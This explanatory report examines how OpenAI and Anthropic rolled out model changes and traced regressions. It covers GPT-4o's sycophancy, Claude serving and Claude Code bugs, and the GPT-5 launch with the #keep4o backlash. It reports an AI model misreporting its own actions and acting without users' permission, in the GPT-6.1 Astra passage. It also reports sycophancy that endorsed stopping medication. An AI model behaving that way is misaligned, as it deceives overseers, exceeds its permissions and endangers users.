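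Complaints would probably have become much easier to notice at 10 per cent, or 50 million weekly users. Even if OpenAI had noticed them only after four days at 1 per cent and four at 10 per cent, the exposure would have equalled 0.44 days at full release, compared with about two days before the real prompt fix. But if nobody had recognized the fault until the end of the 50 per cent stage, exposure would have reached 2.44 days at full release, slightly more than in the real case.

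A slower rollout also needs a different rule for stopping. Before the launch, OpenAI had favourable ratings and uneasy testers, and it gave more weight to the ratings. If it had followed the same rule at every stage, two more weeks of favourable ratings would have given it more reason to continue.

A two-week staged rollout would probably have caught the flattery in its middle stages, through user complaints rather than ratings, if someone reading the complaints could stop the release. Testing for two weeks on only the original small group would more likely have missed it. An offline test for sycophancy could have found the problem sooner than either approach, without exposing any users to it.

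A slower rollout would have been much less useful against the most dangerous answers. According to Infobae, one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. A user who wanted that answer has little reason to press thumbs-down, and such conversations are a tiny share of the total. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, a later account of its work on users in distress, says the relevant conversations are so rare that the company does not rely on measurements of real use alone, but also tests models before release on difficult examples chosen to provoke bad answers.

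### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, including personality, deception, reliability and invented facts, even when the A/B test looked good. It would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and give more weight to the impressions of expert testers. In some cases it would add an "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before launch. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, but it did not promise to release updates more slowly.

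In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because users had found it cold, adding more phrases such as "good question". A change like this might bring flattery back. OpenAI said that internal tests had found no increase in flattery, but it still planned a fast rollout, reaching users worldwide within one day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. It had evidently added the flattery measure that was missing in April, but a one-day rollout left very little time to discover any gaps in that measure.

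OpenAI has also developed tests for some related problems. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares versions of the model and includes new benchmarks for emotional reliance, which the launch process had not covered in April. (A system card is a developer's published safety report on a model.) OpenAI published the addendum on 27 October, more than three weeks after the update went live.

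OpenAI published its documentation sooner in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026) was published on 6 August, the day ChatGPT's default model changed, and distinguishes the new versions from the July ones that remained in Codex and Work. The card for the October models, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), is also dated the day they arrived in ChatGPT and covers health, invented facts and deception. Outside researchers can now tell which version a test result belongs to, which matters when a company changes a model several times under one name.

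OpenAI has announced small changes too. In late May 2026 it told users that GPT-5.5 Instant would write more readable answers with fewer long bulleted lists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*. In April 2025, OpenAI might well have considered such a change too subtle to mention. The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI's practice has changed, though a list of announced updates can't show whether there were also unannounced ones.

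The clearest evidence that behaviour can block a release is OpenAI's decision in 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *新一代AI模型「欺騙」傾向過高 OpenAI煞停發布*, an account of *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting in the Hong Kong newspaper am730, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had become worse in two ways. It was more deceptive when it told users what it had done, and it carried out tasks without their permission, sometimes using outside tools. The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to treat deception as a concern that could block a release. But a model that acts without permission can do damage far beyond a conversation, so the decision is little evidence of whether OpenAI would withhold a chatbot for an unpleasant personality alone.

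OpenAI's promise of an alpha phase is harder to judge, because it applies only "in some cases". Volunteers would poorly represent the average user's opinion, but they could describe a problem in words. One volunteer's comment that the model praised everything could have given OpenAI a reason to design a test for it, which thousands of thumbs-up ratings could not do.

### The GPT-6 Luna update of October 2026

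OpenAI's update to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 also tests these promises, but this time OpenAI was trying to make the model less flattering and had measured the side effects. The updated model serves Free, Go and logged-out ChatGPT users. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only when they reach their GPT-6 message limit. OpenAI published the results in an addendum to Luna's system card, which its *Deployment safety* page lists by the date of the update.

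Besides making more factual errors, the new version scored lower on every health test in the addendum's tables that Infobae reported:

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

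Answers became about 12 per cent shorter, but OpenAI adjusts the main HealthBench score for length, so brevity alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The largest fall was on HealthBench Hard, which has more difficult questions. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's MentalHealthBench score. If the old score was equally uncertain and the two were independent, the drop of 3.05 points is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

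OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had no measure of flattery. In October 2026, it launched another update even though its measurements showed an increase in factual errors. This does not necessarily break its promise to treat factual errors as a possible reason to block a launch, which is different from promising to block every update that makes more of them. The new version was still more accurate than GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of these users had until early October. Less flattery can also protect people, as the medication case suggests.

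Still, the people affected had been using the 7 October version the day before, and for them the update meant more errors. It is hard to judge whether the reduction in flattery made up for this. Infobae cites the technology site Mixed, which noted that OpenAI's announcement contained neither sample conversations nor comparative results for that reduction. The factual error rates appear only in a chart, without figures in the text. OpenAI disclosed that flattery fell and errors rose, which is more than it disclosed in April 2025, but not enough for an outsider to compare the benefit with the harm.

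A canary stage would have revealed little more about the errors OpenAI had already found offline. It could have shown whether the shorter answers helped people finish what they were doing, but only with a better measure than approval. Users may give a thumbs-up to a short, confident answer without noticing that it is wrong, and a thumbs-down to an honest one because it no longer praises them. The April update did well in an approval test because users reward flattery, so an update that removes flattery can do badly in one.

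## Why can a fault that reaches only some users be harder to trace?

The flattering GPT-4o update reached all of that model's users within two days, and OpenAI knew something was wrong two days later. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took much longer to recognize a fault that began affecting fewer than one in a hundred requests to one of its models on 5 August 2025. The company did not open an investigation until late that month.

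Anthropic has published detailed accounts of two such episodes. The first came from the software and machines that run the models, and the second from product settings in Claude Code, its coding assistant. Neither involved a faulty new model, but the lesson still applies to new models because a staged rollout also gives different users different versions at the same time. A user can't tell whether a bad answer comes from a new model, a new setting or a broken server. However, a company that stages a rollout normally knows who has the new version, while Anthropic had no list of the users affected by faults it didn't know existed.

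### Three bugs at once, August and September 2025

The first bug sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing to run its Sonnet 4 model with a longer *context window*, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Those requests got worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the bug began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to the load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

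The second bug corrupted the text. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating probabilities for the next *token*, a word or part of a word, and choosing one. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

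The third bug also affected the choice of tokens. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method sometimes missed the most probable one. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the problem. In late August, Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, depending on how many requests the server handled together and even on whether engineers had their debugging tools switched on.

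Because the second bug affected several models, Anthropic dealt with it model by model. Willison quotes a notice from that August in which the company says it had rolled back a change to its serving software for Opus 4.1, its largest model, after 56.5 hours of worse answers, and was doing the same for Opus 4. The dates match the second bug, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The company's count of the problems also grew as it investigated. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, listed two bugs and called both resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models listed as affected by the second bug. Its full account on 17 September described three bugs and showed that the routing fix, which it had begun to deploy on 4 September, did not reach all of its own platform until the 16th.

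### How sticky routing concentrated the harm

About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during the routing error had at least one message go to the wrong server. The share of requests misrouted could have been much lower, because each person sends many. At the initial rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sent 45 requests, each routed independently, would have had a 30 per cent chance of at least one going to the wrong server.

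Anthropic's routing was *sticky*. Once a server had answered a request, follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server, so the requests were not independent. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each and 1 per cent of messages are misrouted. With independent routing, about 180 people get a bad answer, and nearly all of them get only one. With perfectly sticky routing, ten people get 20 bad answers each and the other 990 get none.

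Both cases produce 200 bad answers, but the complaints would be very different. With independent routing, many people would have a slightly odd experience that they might not report, whereas sticky routing would leave ten people certain that Claude had become much worse, and nearly everybody they asked would disagree. Keeping each person on one version makes complaints easier to interpret in a planned rollout, but it helps much less when the company doesn't know that two versions exist.

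### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bugs

Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try changes by hand, and releases them to small canary groups first. It does not report what the canary groups showed for each of these changes, but it says its evaluations missed the faults users were describing. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, a coding assistant that writes a syntax error may run the program, see the error and correct it. The task counts as a success, although the user waited longer and paid for more text.

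Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on *noisy* evaluations, whose scores vary by chance even when nothing has changed. A small drop in such a score is easy to dismiss. Testing the model on a correctly configured server could not have revealed the routing error, because the error sent requests to the wrong server.

Engineers could have learned more by reading the bad conversations, but Anthropic's privacy rules limit when they may do so, particularly if the user has not submitted the conversation as feedback. These limits protect people who tell Claude private things, but they also meant that the company often had a complaint on social media without the conversation that prompted it.

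Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but Anthropic did not connect the two at first. The change was routine, and the company had deployed the code behind the other two bugs only a few days earlier.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The second episode began on 4 March 2026, when Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default *effort* setting from high to medium. The setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers, and Anthropic lowered it because some users had waited so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* calls the original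 decision "the wrong tradeoff".

The next change, on 26 March, concerned caching. Claude Code sends the earlier conversation, including the model's past reasoning, back to the model at every turn, and the servers temporarily store the processed text to avoid processing it again. If the user leaves for a while, the servers discard this copy and have to process the conversation again when the next message arrives. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete it again at every later turn of that session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The repeated deletions also made the stored copies useless, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits unusually fast.

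On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. It limited Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 words for a final answer. Together with other changes to the prompt, the instruction made the model worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

| Dates in 2026 | Faulty changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Lower default effort |
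| 26 March–6 April | Lower default effort and caching bug |
| 7–9 April | Caching bug |
| 10–15 April | None of the three |
| 16–20 April | Limit on wordiness |

The last change arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, but it also affected people who stayed on Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Someone who switched to Opus 4.7 that day and found it disappointing had no way to tell whether the model or the instruction was the cause.

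### How the caching bug stayed hidden

The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle for an hour, which testers rarely do. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but it was ordinary use for some customers. Commenting on Anthropic's account in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) wrote that he had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he did more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

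Two unrelated experiments then made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company and changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic therefore missed the bug even when it tested the version customers had. It took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

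InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that internal use failed to catch the faults because staff had different builds. Anthropic's own account attributes the difficulty to the two experiments. But Anthropic also promises that more staff will use the exact public build instead of the one for testing new features, which suggests that the difference in builds mattered.

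### What the 3 per cent drop measured

Anthropic had tested the limit on wordiness for several weeks before release and found no regression. During the investigation, it used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, a method called *ablation*. It found a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The 3 per cent figure applies only to the prompt, not to the other two faults. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say whether the score fell by 3 percentage points or by 3 per cent of its earlier value. The evaluation was one of a broader set, so chance may have contributed to the result, although the drop in both models makes pure chance less likely. InfoQ describes the result as a 3 per cent drop in quality, but one evaluation can't establish that.

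### Why the reports contradicted each other

Between 26 March and 6 April, Claude Code users who kept the default effort got shallower reasoning, and those who returned to idle sessions encountered forgetfulness. Some users had both problems, some had only one, and those who had chosen high effort and always started new sessions had neither.

Suppose two users with forgetful sessions follow the advice to raise the effort setting. The first also starts a new session, sees a great improvement and tells everyone that the higher setting caused it. The second stays in the old session, where the caching bug is still active, and reports that the setting makes little difference. Both describe their experience correctly, but an engineer who assumes a single cause has to disbelieve one of them.

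A known change can also distract from an unknown one. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had answered complaints by pointing to the lower effort setting. Two days later, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that Anthropic had responded to questions with Cherny's March post about the setting. The explanation was true, but by then Anthropic had restored the old default and fixed the caching bug, a separate cause of complaints.

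Outsiders had the same difficulty. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and concluded that Claude had begun to edit code before researching it properly and that its reasoning had become shallower. According to InfoQ, her findings fit the causes Anthropic later named, though Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her findings. Cherny, posting as bcherny on the discussion site Hacker News, replied that one change in the period had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it. Anyone who measured reasoning by the visible text could therefore mistake a display change for a worse model.

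When a fault reaches everyone on one date, users can compare experiences and the company can check what it changed that day. This partly explains why OpenAI so quickly recognized that GPT-4o was flattering users. Flattery is also easier to notice than forgetfulness because it is visible in a single answer.

A fault that takes longer to trace does not necessarily do more harm. If traffic was steady, the fault that affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests over the 24 days to 29 August produced as many bad answers as a fault in every request would have produced in under five hours. Even if it had then affected 16 per cent of requests until the fix began on 4 September, the total would have equalled less than 1.2 days of a fault in every request. Partial exposure limited the total harm, although it let the fault last for weeks, and sticky routing made some users bear much more of that harm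 than others.

### Changing one thing at a time

The simplest remedy is to avoid overlapping changes. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its guidance for engineers who run large services, strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries affect each other's results. This slows releases, and a company that releases something every day can't test each release alone for a week.

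Very large services can't follow this advice. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes Microsoft's Azure cloud, which had more than 300 deployments a day, with about 45 per cent of server clusters receiving several in a day. Azure's monitoring system matches each fault to recent deployments by time, place and software version, then ranks the likely causes. Over eight months, in one class of deployments, it caught 155 critical failures early, and about 92 per cent of its alarms were correct. But it relies on signals such as crashes, restarts and failed calls, which a chatbot usually doesn't produce when it gives a worse answer.

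Companies can also let changes overlap deliberately if they assign users to each one randomly and independently. With two changes, each given to half the users, a quarter of users have both, a quarter have neither, a quarter have only the first, and a quarter have only the second. The company can then estimate the effect of each change and check whether their combined effect is worse than the sum of their separate effects. But each additional change doubles the number of groups, from four with two changes to 1,024 with ten, so most groups soon have too few users to test.

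### Labels on answers and an unchanged group

A *version label* records which model, system prompt, effort setting, program version and group of servers the company used to produce an answer. Suppose users complain about 2 per cent of normal answers and 10 per cent of misrouted ones. If the company misroutes 0.8 per cent of requests, the overall complaint rate rises only from 2 to 2.064 per cent. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting that rise takes about 780,000 requests in each group. If labels let the company compare misrouted requests directly with the rest, it needs about 140 in each group.

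Labels would also have eased the conflict with privacy, because engineers can count complaints by server without reading any conversation. Engineers can't identify every cause from labels, though. Anthropic's third bug depended on details that they might not have thought to record, such as how many requests a server was handling together.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints in autumn 2025 that Codex had got worse. The team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had served it. They found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older machines performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team also removed over 60 feature flags to reduce the number of possible explanations.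 Sixty independent on/off flags allow about a billion billion combinations, although most would never occur in practice.

During its investigation, OpenAI had all its staff use the same setup as customers, which is close to what Anthropic later promised. This remedy can miss faults too. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the programmer johnzfitch traces another Codex fault to start-up code that ran only in release builds from 1 October 2025. OpenAI's investigation that month did not find the fault, and he reported it in January.

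An *unchanged group*, a small control group that the company keeps on the same settings through several rollouts, serves a different purpose from labels. If Anthropic had kept 1 per cent of Claude Code users on the settings of 3 March, it could have compared them with everyone else at any time and seen the combined effect of all later changes. The comparison would not have identified the cause, but it could have shown that the complaints were more than ordinary variation. The drawback is that users in the group wait longer for improvements. The group also does not help when it shares the faulty part, as it would have if the load balancer had sent its requests to the wrong servers too. Google therefore recommends fixed limits on errors and delays alongside the comparison.

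### Testing the live service

After the first episode, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. Frequent tests are useful only if they include enough tasks. In January 2026, a Hacker News commenter who said he had co-authored the coding benchmark SWE-bench criticized an outside test of Claude Code that apparently ran 50 tasks once a day. If the model passes 60 per cent of tasks, chance alone can give each day's score a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points. He recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day.

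The faults of spring 2026 were in Claude Code and two related products, so tests of the servers would not necessarily have caught them. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that its servers and API were unaffected. To catch such faults, live tests have to include the program the customer uses, with its real settings and with sessions that have been idle for an hour.

### Anthropic's promise of slower rollouts

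In April 2026, Anthropic promised soak periods, broader evaluations and gradual rollouts for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt.

Keeping the promise depends on someone recognizing which changes it covers. Anthropic meant the caching change to save users time and money, so an engineer might have classified it as harmless. The limit on wordiness had already gone through weeks of internal testing, so a soak period might not have stopped it either.

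Soak periods can make overlaps more common because they lengthen each rollout. The average number of changes in progress equals the number started each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one takes. A team that starts two changes a week averages two in progress if each takes one week, and eight if each takes four. The team should therefore either start fewer changes or introduce good labels before lengthening its rollouts.

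There is little evidence since then. On 19 June 2026, about 3 per cent of Claude Code's Pro and Max subscribers saw a wrong usage limit, and some could not send messages. Anthropic fixed the fault and announced it, with the share affected, on the same day, according to ASCII.jp's *Claude Code、誤って利用制限 影響ユーザーはリセット対応* (2026). This was much faster than in either earlier episode, but a blocked message is far easier to notice than slightly worse code. Anthropic also did not say in the announcement that the share was small because of a gradual rollout.

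According to the Vietnamese news report *Anthropic tặng lượt reset hạn mức Claude cho thuê bao trả phí*, Anthropic acknowledged in November that recent technical faults had used up some customers' allowances too quickly. It had fixed some of the problems and offered paying subscribers a reset of their limits. The April promise covers changes that could make the model less intelligent, so it may not cover faults in counting usage.

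## What happened when GPT-5 replaced ChatGPT's older models at once?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, the change was obvious, whereas Claude's users had struggled to establish that anything had changed. But so much changed on the same day that it was hard to tell which change any particular complaint was about. OpenAI reversed part of the launch after about a day and more of it within the week.

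### From launch to reversal

On 7 August, GPT-5 became the default for signed-in users as it reached their accounts. OpenAI retired eight older models from ChatGPT at the same time, including GPT-4o, the previous default, and o3, which reasoned at length before answering. According to release notes quoted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025), old conversations would reopen in the closest new equivalent. A chat begun with GPT-4o would continue in GPT-5, and one begun with o3 in GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning version.

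Complaints filled ChatGPT's main forum on Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. One post, by a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, received 10,000 upvotes.

Around noon Pacific time on Friday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. In a longer update that day (reproduced in Willison, 2025), he said the automatic switcher between fast and slow reasoning had been broken for "a chunk of the day" on Thursday. He also promised to double Plus users' GPT-5 limits and make it clearer which model was answering.

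The protest continued over the weekend. On Sunday Altman announced a limit of 3,000 reasoning messages a week for paying users. He conceded that suddenly removing models people depended on in their work "was a mistake". Platformer also dates his promise to restore GPT-4o to Sunday, but he had made it on Friday.

On Tuesday 12 August, OpenAI put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users, who no longer had to turn on a setting for older models first, according to VentureBeat. Free users did not get it back. A separate setting brought back o3 and several other models, but GPT-4.5 returned only for the expensive Pro plan because it needed so many processors. Users could also now choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" for GPT-5. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal of GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026.

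### Gradual access, immediate loss

OpenAI rolled out GPT-5 gradually across accounts, but each account lost its older models as soon as it received GPT-5. Users had no warning and could not postpone the change. TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch* reported that GPT-5 replaced the earlier models "with immediate effect".

Making a rollout stage smaller reduces the number of people who lose the old model, but not how much each of them loses. If a company moves 10 per cent of its users to a new model and removes the old one from their menus, a person in that group who needs the old model to finish a job that afternoon is no better off than if everyone had switched.

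Staging can still protect people whom the rollout has not reached. OpenAI planned to give GPT-5 to Enterprise and Edu customers a week after the launch, so the reversal may have kept many of them, and some Plus subscribers late in the rollout, from losing GPT-4o. But OpenAI had announced the retirements with the launch and gave no sign that it would reconsider them if the first users objected.

Users who already had GPT-5 needed a period with both the old and new models in the menu. OpenAI gave companies that used its API such a period by keeping the old models available there. In the same day's entry in its *ChatGPT release notes*, it also gave 30 days' notice that it would retire Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT. Users objected during those 30 days, and on 9 September OpenAI decided to keep the feature while it worked on their complaints. OpenAI heard the objections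 to removing GPT-4o only after it had removed the model.

### Four changes on one day

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), describes a system in which a fast model answered most questions and a reasoning model took the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reached their usage limit, a smaller "mini" model took over. 9to5Mac reported on launch day that the exact limits were unclear.

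| Change | What a user might notice |
|---|---|
| New models | A different tone and different mistakes |
| Automatic switcher | Good and bad answers to similar questions |
| Shorter menu | No way back to GPT-4o or o3 |
| New usage limits | Weaker answers after heavy use |

The first, second or fourth change could each cause a disappointing answer, and the third stopped users from asking the old model the same question. Paying users could at least avoid the switcher by selecting GPT-5 Thinking themselves.

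The switcher's failure made first impressions especially unreliable. Suppose the fast model gets 60 per cent of hard questions right and the reasoning model gets 90 per cent. A working switcher that sends four out of five hard questions to the reasoning model, and the rest to the fast model, gets 84 per cent right. If it breaks and sends them all to the fast model, that falls to 60 per cent. A subscriber who used to get 80 per cent right by picking o3 by hand would conclude that GPT-5 was much worse, although the repaired system would be slightly better. OpenAI has not said where the broken switcher sent questions, but Altman said the failure made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

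On Friday, OpenAI also changed how the switcher decided how much reasoning a question needed. If answers improved that day, users couldn't tell whether the repair or the new rule was responsible. Outside experts were also guessing about how the switcher worked. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies such routers, said he believed OpenAI's router sometimes split one question between models and combined answers that contradicted each other, but he could not confirm it.

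OpenAI had better information than its users, since it could presumably check its records to see which model had written an answer. But from a complaint alone that ChatGPT had become cold or stupid, OpenAI could not tell whether the user disliked the new model, had been affected by the broken switcher, or wanted GPT-4o back. Accounts still waiting for GPT-5 could have served as a control group if OpenAI had chosen them at random, but the comparison would have measured only the combined effect of all four changes.

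OpenAI could have separated the changes by adding GPT-5 to the existing menu, turning on the switcher later and removing the old models last. But people who never open the menu would have kept using GPT-4o during the first step.

### Demand for machines

Altman said on Friday that the rollout was taking longer than planned. As an example of its scale, he said API traffic had about doubled in 24 hours. The API and ChatGPT probably ran on the same machines, so outside developers trying GPT-5 would have left less capacity for moving ChatGPT accounts to it. OpenAI couldn't have predicted from a small first stage in ChatGPT how many developers would try the model on the first day.

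The reversal was harder because OpenAI had to find machines for GPT-4o and for doubled limits for Plus users while it was still short of capacity for the launch. The shortage may have helped in one way, because it left more accounts on the old models when Altman changed his mind.

### Work, choice and attachment

Platformer divides the complaints into professional and personal ones. The professional complaints were often about disrupted routines. Someone who has spent months learning how to phrase requests for GPT-4o, and which of its mistakes to look for, has to relearn much of this for GPT-5, even if GPT-5 is better on average. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's answers were about 45 per cent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error in a test with web search, but this large improvement doesn't help a novelist whose prompts no longer produce the right voice.

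Other users objected to losing the choice of model, a complaint that did not depend on wanting GPT-4o. They had paid for access to several models, and now OpenAI chose for them. Some suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models, and had no easy way to check.

The personal complaint was that GPT-5 seemed cold compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less effusive after the sycophancy episode that spring. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent, and OpenAI acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied. Some of the users who found GPT-5 cold were therefore noticing an intended change, though they may have been wrong about what it was. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, rejects in its title the claim that the newer models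 had lost their empathy.

These losses call for different remedies. A few weeks of access to both the old and new models would let people rebuild their work routines, and a menu with more models would let them choose again. Neither would give much lasting help to someone who regards a particular model as a friend, because OpenAI will eventually retire it.

### Studies of the protest

The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag on X from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment. Six per cent described both, so about a third described at least one.

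Lai also tested whether losing the choice turned private disappointment into a protest about rights. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7 per cent used the language of rights, against 14.9 per cent of those that didn't. Among the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced", 16 did (51.6 per cent). This fits the theory that people resist a restriction more strongly when someone openly imposes it on them. But 31 posts is a small sample, and the full set of 1,482 posts came from just 381 accounts. People who are already angry about their rights may also be more likely to write "forced". Lai calls the removal of choice "a key catalyst" in the abstract, but a correlation within nine days of posts can't establish that.

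In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from the first two days, more than 90 per cent of them from X. He found emotional attachment in 78 per cent of the 74 Japanese posts and 38 per cent of the 76 English ones, and attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. He didn't test this explanation, and the two groups may have differed in many other ways. Naito put each post in a single category and chose the more emotional one when a post was ambiguous, which may partly explain why his English figure is higher than Lai's. He recommends gradual rollouts with a short period in which both models are available. The August launch was gradual but had no such period.

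A much larger collection of posts shows a wider range of motives. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used a language model to classify 61,846 original #keep4o posts in 38 languages, published by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40 per cent gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o. Among these, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style or the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent. A post could have two reasons. The collection runs past GPT-4o's final retirement, so it covers the long campaign to keep the model as well as the initial reaction in August 2025.

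*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compares opinions before and after each new model, using 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems from October 2022 to December 2025. The posts were not selected by a protest slogan. The paper describes a backlash after GPT-5 and a recovery around GPT-5.1, which arrived in November. By then OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for paying users and made GPT-5 warmer, and it kept GPT-5 available alongside GPT-5.1 for three months. Any of these changes, or a better model, could explain the recovery. Opinion of OpenAI had also been worsening for years, with the share of negative posts rising from 27 per cent in late 2022 to 46 per cent in late 2025, so the GPT-5 launch can't account for all the hostility that followed it.

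### The earlier case of Replika

Replika is an app whose chatbot acts as a friend or partner, and about half its users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot. In 2023 its developer removed erotic roleplay, and chatbots that used to take part now answered "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treats the removal as a natural experiment, meaning a sudden outside change that lets researchers compare people's behaviour before and after. It hypothesises that users would see the altered chatbot as a different individual, and that this would affect their mental health.

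Posts related to mental health rose from 0.13 to 0.65 per cent of all posts on Replika's Reddit forum after the update, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), which summarizes a Harvard Business School working paper. The share rose fivefold but was still only about 1 post in 150. The update may also have drawn distressed users to the forum while contented ones stayed away, so the result is good evidence that a sudden change hurt some people but can't reliably show how many.

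Replika sold companionship, so its developer could expect users to become attached. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, and Altman seemed surprised that people had formed such strong bonds with one of its models. Replika's users kept a companion with the same name, but it behaved differently, whereas ChatGPT's users lost a model that still existed, so OpenAI could restore it within days.

### OpenAI's case for a single system

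Before GPT-5, subscribers had to choose among models whose names, such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high, gave little idea of what each was good for. Altman called the menu a "very confusing mess". OpenAI's guide for workplace users, also titled *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), says that people no longer need to find the "right" model for a task. Willison agrees that the old menu was bad, and points out that many people stayed on GPT-4o by default and missed a year of improvements. The switcher gave them access to a reasoning model even if they didn't know it existed.

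A single system can also save money, because the company can send easy questions to a cheaper model. OpenAI also had a safety reason to move people away from GPT-4o. Days before the launch, it had acknowledged that the model sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-4o may have been harming some of the people who were most distressed by losing it, although losing it abruptly could harm them too.

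These are strong arguments for making GPT-5 the default, but weaker ones for removing every other model on the same day. From 12 August, users who didn't choose a model got the automatic system, while paying users could choose an older model from the menu. This kept most of the simplicity, but OpenAI had to run more models. The safety argument is different, because keeping an old model in the menu leaves it available to the people most attached to it.

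### How many users did the protesters represent?

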